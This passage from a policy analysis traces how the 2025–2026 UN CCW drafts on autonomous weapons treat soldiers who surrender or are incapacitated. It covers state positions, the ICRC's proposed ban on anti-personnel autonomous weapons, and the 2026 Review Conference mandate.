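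Read literally, this line would have prohibited autonomous weapons from attacking people, since a soldier is not an object. Its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, but it would also have protected a surrendering soldier without requiring software to recognise his raised hands.

UNODA lists one more rolling text, dated 5 June 2026. On 7 July the chair turned the elements into a draft report, which no longer included the restriction. The table shows the changes that matter most to people who surrender or are incapacitated.

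| Version | Relevant content |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Restricts use to military objectives by nature |
| 18 December 2025 | Restricts use to "military objects"; limits target types, duration, area and number of engagements; calls for deactivation or self-destruction |
| 7 July 2026 | No longer restricts use to military objectives by nature; requires weapons to be predictable and reliable |
| Chair's suggestions for the September 2026 session | Drop the number of engagements; put control before human judgement |
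| 3 September 2026 | Drops the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law |

The chair explained the last of these deletions on 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph and left the issue to future negotiations.

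The group adopted its final report the next day. The chair later summarised it for the CCW's parties, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a definition, the applicable law, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. In this summary, he did not mention people who are hors de combat.

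### What the general duty covers

The December text allows armies to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war. That law includes Article 41, so killing someone who is clearly surrendering is as unlawful with an autonomous weapon as with a rifle. States could argue that this makes a separate sentence about surrender unnecessary, but the text includes one prohibiting attacks on civilians, which existing law also forbids.

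Two of the text's prohibitions could apply to a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. One covers weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). This prohibition is easy to avoid, because a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be lawful to use against an unattended radar.

The other prohibition, which is more useful, bars the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. If a commander expects soldiers in a trench to surrender and his drone cannot hold fire when they do, he cannot limit its effects as Article 41 requires. This reading is reasonable, but a state that wanted to use the drone could say that the clause concerns only indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC itself links the clause to the ban on such attacks.

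The text also lists the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, which are all mainly about civilians. In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, Ukraine warned that an incomplete list could make some principles seem more important than others. It wanted to add humanity and military necessity. Including humanity would at least have referred indirectly to people who can no longer fight.

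In the same debate, Sri Lanka said that machines cannot perform some kinds of reasoning, such as identifying surrender. But the amendments that the United States, Israel, Norway and China read out did not mention surrender. These states were arguing about how much control people need over a weapon, and protecting people who have surrendered was a side issue.

The general duty also does not resolve existing disagreements. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated just before the group adopted the report that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 41. States outside the Protocol must still spare people who are hors de combat under the Geneva Conventions and customary law, but they may interpret that duty differently. The United States, for example, protects only soldiers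 whose surrender an attacker can feasibly accept.

### Which weapons the text covers

The group's definition depends on what a weapon can do, as the chair stressed before the group adopted it. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on what a weapon's designers intended. Defining weapons by capability closes a gap in the American definition, under which a weapon may stop counting as autonomous while an operator has to approve each strike. The group's definition covers such a weapon if changing one setting would let it attack without approval.

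The definition is less helpful for munitions that lock on to a target, because it excludes weapons that engage a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. The chair recorded, as an example of such a group, a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The definition still covers a weapon if the attackers choose only a class of targets, such as armed men, and the software decides who belongs to it.

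Ireland objected that the exclusion does not account for how much time passes after people choose the target. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several states supported the proposal. Their concern applies to a drone that loses its video link after lock-on.

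Bangladesh wanted to change "a specific group of targets" to "a group of specific targets". In its view, the original wording could let the software pick individuals from a broader category, while the new wording would make clear that a person had chosen each target. Bangladesh's version comes close to requiring a human decision about every person under attack. The chair kept the original wording and relied on his recorded explanation.

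### Which safeguards have a counterpart

The December 2025 text can be compared with the safeguards one by one.

| Safeguard | Nearest wording in the December text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | Limits on duration and geographical scope | Any figure, and any limit on the age of the last human observation |
| Cap on engagements | Limit on the number of engagements | Any figure |
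| Human confirmation | A human assesses legal obligations; measures against automation bias | Approval of each strike on a person |
| Hold-fire default | None | Everything |
| Re-verification | None | Everything |
| Abort | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction | A way to call off one particular strike |
| Bar on striking the wounded again | None | Everything |
| Alerts, escort and custody | None | Everything |
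| Narrower target rules | Limits on types of targets; use only against "military objects" | An explicit ban on targeting people |
| Surrender signals | None | Everything |
| Records of strikes | Internal mechanisms to investigate incidents | A duty to keep the video |

Most of the safeguards that have a counterpart in the text are ones that planners apply before launch. The text contains almost no safeguards for the search, the terminal phase or the aftermath, when a person is most likely to surrender or collapse in front of the weapon.

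Suppose an army fits a drone with a self-destruct mechanism, releases it for five minutes over one square kilometre and limits it to one engagement. A responsible commander approves the mission after a lawyer has assessed it. The drone satisfies every operational measure in the December text except the line about military objects, yet it can still kill a soldier who raises his hands when it is 100 metres away. Only the general duty to obey the law forbids this, and the drone has no means of carrying out that duty.

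The words "and/or" weaken the measure on deactivation. An army can comply by fitting a self-destruct timer without a radio link, so nobody could stop the weapon early. The text also does not require that the person who could deactivate the weapon be able to see its camera feed.

Some of the broader measures could be developed into real protection. Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, and by July 2026 it also called for realistic and variable operational environments. Such tests could easily include people who raise their hands, limp or lie still, but an army could also leave them out. The draft would also have states prevent automation bias "as much as possible", without specifying how. The Human Flag Association's paper on surrender signals is on the group's list of documents, but nothing in the December text corresponds to it.

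### Control before launch or throughout the attack

For the final session, the chair suggested that people could control an autonomous weapon directly or indirectly, as long as they determined from the expected effects of the attack that it would comply with the law. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. The difference matters greatly if a soldier surrenders after launch, because the chair's wording would allow the commander to finish making the judgement beforehand, while Ireland's would require some way to respond to the surrender.

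Singapore replied that human control throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy and could not work in practice. It gave the example, recorded in the United Nations transcript, of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. This is a good objection for systems that intercept missiles, but a much weaker one for a drone that spends ten minutes looking for soldiers.

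Finland raised the more precise problem that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon's software can abort at any point. That is too optimistic, because a munition needs time to turn away, but software can still abort later than a distant operator can. The argument supports requiring weapons that target people to carry software that can recognise surrender and break off the attack, but Finland used it only to propose deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system" from Ireland's sentence.

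Norway thought that Singapore had misunderstood the proposal. In Norway's reading, the proposal did not require people to control the weapon constantly, but they must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one. Norway suggested adding that this includes cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment. It based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57 of the Protocol. That duty concerns civilians, but Norway's wording was broad enough to cover a surrender, and it is the closest that any of these states came to proposing re-verification.

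Pakistan explained that a commander can act carefully and still be unable to stop the weapon. If the text required only care, the commander's duty would end once he decided in good faith, before launch, that the attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon did next.

Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers could take it to mean continuous supervision. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Israel also opposed the requirement that people determine whether an attack will comply with the law, since this could mean a human decision for each use.

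As Israel argues, good design can protect people when nobody is watching, and a default of holding fire is one way to do this. But Israel did not propose a hold-fire default, and it wanted the text to present all the listed measures as tools that armies may use where appropriate.

### A minimum or a list of options

The states also disagreed about whether armies have to apply every measure on the list. Canada held that the measures depend on context, are not existing obligations, and do not all have to be applied together. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The ICRC answered that every measure is necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details can vary, and that the list is already a minimum. It pointed out that the text sets no maximum area or duration, so an army can fit the limits to the mission.

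Canada's position makes sense for a fixed gun that defends a ship against missiles, because limiting the number of engagements could leave the crew defenceless. For weapons that attack people, the ICRC has the better argument, because relying on only one measure would leave a gap. A time limit still stops the weapon if jamming cuts the link to its operator, and a way to deactivate it lets the operator stop it before the time runs out.

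The chair's solution was an introductory sentence that Norway described as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This helped the negotiations, but it lets each army interpret the list as it chooses.

The cap on engagements was especially contentious in the talks. The chair's suggestions for the September session left it out, and Denmark welcomed the deletion. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the cap restored. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" already covers the number of engagements, but argued that people need concrete guidance. It described a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of strikes. If the person authorising more strikes looks at current video, they may notice that the remaining soldiers have surrendered.

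Belgium also criticised the draft for prohibiting substantial changes to a weapon's mission unless a human made or authorised them, without specifying which human. That person could be an employee of the weapon's manufacturer, who might know nothing about the battle. Belgium wanted it to be the system's operator.

### The United States, Russia and China

The United States offered the clearest wording on aborting an attack. According to the United Nations transcript, it proposed listing measures that would, as far as feasible, let people divert, pause or call off a strike, or monitor the weapon and intervene when the law requires. This goes further than the December text, under which a self-destruct mechanism is enough. The United States presented its proposal as an answer to Ireland's concern that a long time may pass between the human judgement and the strike.

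The measure calls for intervention only where "feasible", so it would require nothing of an army that buys a drone without a radio link, because intervention would never be feasible. The United States said that intervention and deactivation are sometimes not feasible. It regards only three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. An officer could meet all three requirements without considering whether enemy soldiers might surrender.

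The American delegation also wanted to replace "timely" deactivation with deactivation once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose, following the CCW's rules on mines. The reworded measure would not help a soldier who surrenders while his comrades fight on, because the weapon would still have a military purpose, but the separate measure on cancelling an engagement would.

China called human control the core of the text but wanted fewer concrete limits. It found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive, and its proposed version would keep the types of targets but remove the limits on time and area. On deactivation, it preferred that developers build in suitable functions "as needed".

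Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It told the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that human control is important but each state should choose its form. Under that approach, a state could count a commander's decision to launch as sufficient control.

### Banning or regulating weapons that target people

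The ICRC wants to add a paragraph, 35 bis, that would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and of those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. A companion paragraph, 36(b) bis, would restore the restriction to military objectives by nature.

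In its working paper, the ICRC gives three main reasons for the ban. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers and attacks that breach the rule against denying quarter. It expects police and security forces to start using the weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of them.

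Like other narrow target rules, the ban would not depend on software recognising surrender, so it would also protect someone lying unconscious. But a crew standing next to their tank could still die when a drone attacks it. Piloted drones, which killed the wounded soldiers in the documented Ukrainian cases, would remain lawful. Munitions that follow a person chosen by an operator would also remain lawful, because the group's definition excludes them.

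A ban would also be hard to verify. The same drone can carry a target profile for vehicles or for people, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside which one a crew will load. The ICRC's wording covers how armies use a weapon as well as how they design it, so loading a prohibited profile would be a breach, but someone would still have to detect it.

States that prefer regulation argue that existing law is sufficient and that the right measures depend on the circumstances. In 2025 eleven of them, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, submitted draft articles with prohibitions and other measures based on the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The best argument for their side is Arkin's, that an uncrewed weapon can wait because no crew is at risk.

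Whether a ban would save lives depends on what armies would use instead. The invented detector described earlier missed 4 of 20 protected people. If the army shelled the same positions, it could hit all 20, because shelling cannot distinguish protected people from others. If it sent piloted drones whose crews recognised nine surrenders in ten, it would hit 2. A ban is therefore more attractive where piloted drones are a practical alternative than where armies would use artillery.

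The case for regulation would be much stronger if the proposed rules contained the safeguards it depends on. An autonomous weapon can spare people who surrender or collapse more reliably than a soldier only if it is required to check for signs of surrender, hold fire when it detects them and be able to break off an attack. The December text requires none of this, and states that favour regulation mostly tried to loosen the measures it did contain. Unless these states accept binding requirements like these, the ICRC's proposed ban would better protect people who surrender or collapse.

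In September, supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people were willing to negotiate from a draft that lacked one. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft and seek the ban during negotiations. The ICRC also called the draft a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

### The September report and the November mandate

The group finished late, after the chair proposed on Friday 4 September to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and called delegates back for 7.30 that evening. He dates the adoption to that Friday, while *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement to Saturday.

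The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Austria joined the consensus but complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol because it thought more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Türkiye stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

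Support for negotiations had grown by August, when more than 70 states, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the Review Conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, raised the campaign's count to 98. The legal news service JURIST describes these states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

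JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement on treaty negotiations. Decisions required consensus, so the support of 98 states was not enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law is sufficient. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol.

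The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots said the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

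Under the compromise, the group now has to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. It could restore the cap on engagements, adopt Norway's wording on reassessment and add a sentence on people who are hors de combat, but any party can still block each of these changes. Even if the group agrees on a binding protocol by the end of 2028, the protocol will apply only to states that choose to join it, because the CCW lets its parties accept each protocol separately.
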